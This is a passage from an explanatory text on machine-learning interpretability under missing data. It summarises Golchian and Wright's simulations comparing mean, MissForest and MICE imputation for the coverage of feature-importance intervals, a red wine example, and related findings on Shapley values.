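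They generated 1,000 rows of correlated normal features, with a label that was either a linear or a non-linear function of them plus noise. They deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values in the affected columns and filled the gaps with one of four imputers:

- Mean imputation puts the column's average in every gap.
- MissForest predicts each missing value with random forests and produces one completed table.
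- MICE PMM produces several tables. It predicts a missing value from the other columns, then copies a real value from a row with a similar prediction.
- MICE RF also produces several tables, but uses random forests.

MICE (multivariate imputation by chained equations) works through the columns in turn. The researchers used it to make 10, 20 or 40 completed tables, depending on the share of missing values. They resampled each table up to 20 times, trained a model on each sample and combined the importance scores with Rubin's formula. With 40% of values missing, one experiment could therefore involve 800 models. They repeated every experiment 1,000 times and compared the intervals with scores from data with no missing values.

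When 40% of the values were missing, both single-imputation methods gave intervals with coverage well below 95%. Mean imputation was especially poor for SHAP scores and permutation importance. Multiple imputation usually came close to 95%, with MICE PMM best for linear data and MICE RF best for non-linear data. With only 10% missing, MissForest had almost the same coverage as complete data. Golchian and Wright plot the coverage rates without listing them, so the exact differences are hard to state.

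The good coverage of multiple imputation in these experiments was partly luck, because two errors often cancelled. Resampling underestimates the variance, which gave poor coverage even for complete data unless the researchers applied a correction, while MICE overestimates it. As a result, MICE sometimes had better coverage than the complete data. The researchers warn that the errors may not cancel elsewhere. Coverage could also fall when whether a value was missing depended on the value itself, as when people with high incomes decline to report them.

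Mean imputation biases the scores as well as the intervals. In a linear model with independent features, a value equal to the average gets a SHAP score of zero. If the average replaces 40% of a column's values, the column's mean absolute score falls by 40% even when its weight in the model is correct. The intervals can become narrower as more data go missing, because the repeated average makes the column look less variable than it is.

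Golchian and Wright found the same pattern in measurements of 1,599 red wines after deleting 40% of the values. The model's mean squared error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 with MICE PMM and 0.48 with mean imputation. Mean imputation drastically underestimated the importance of alcohol, the most important feature, and gave it a narrower interval than with complete data.

These results are clearer evidence for using multiple imputation to fill in incomplete tables than the LEX experiments are for using it to hide features. With incomplete tables, the benefit comes largely from measuring uncertainty, which matters less when explaining a single prediction.

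Prediction error was a useful warning in the wine example, but Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* that a lower error does not necessarily mean more accurate Shapley values. They also found that explanations from XGBoost, a boosted-tree program that accepts missing values, can differ seriously depending on whether it handles the gaps itself or an imputer fills them before training.
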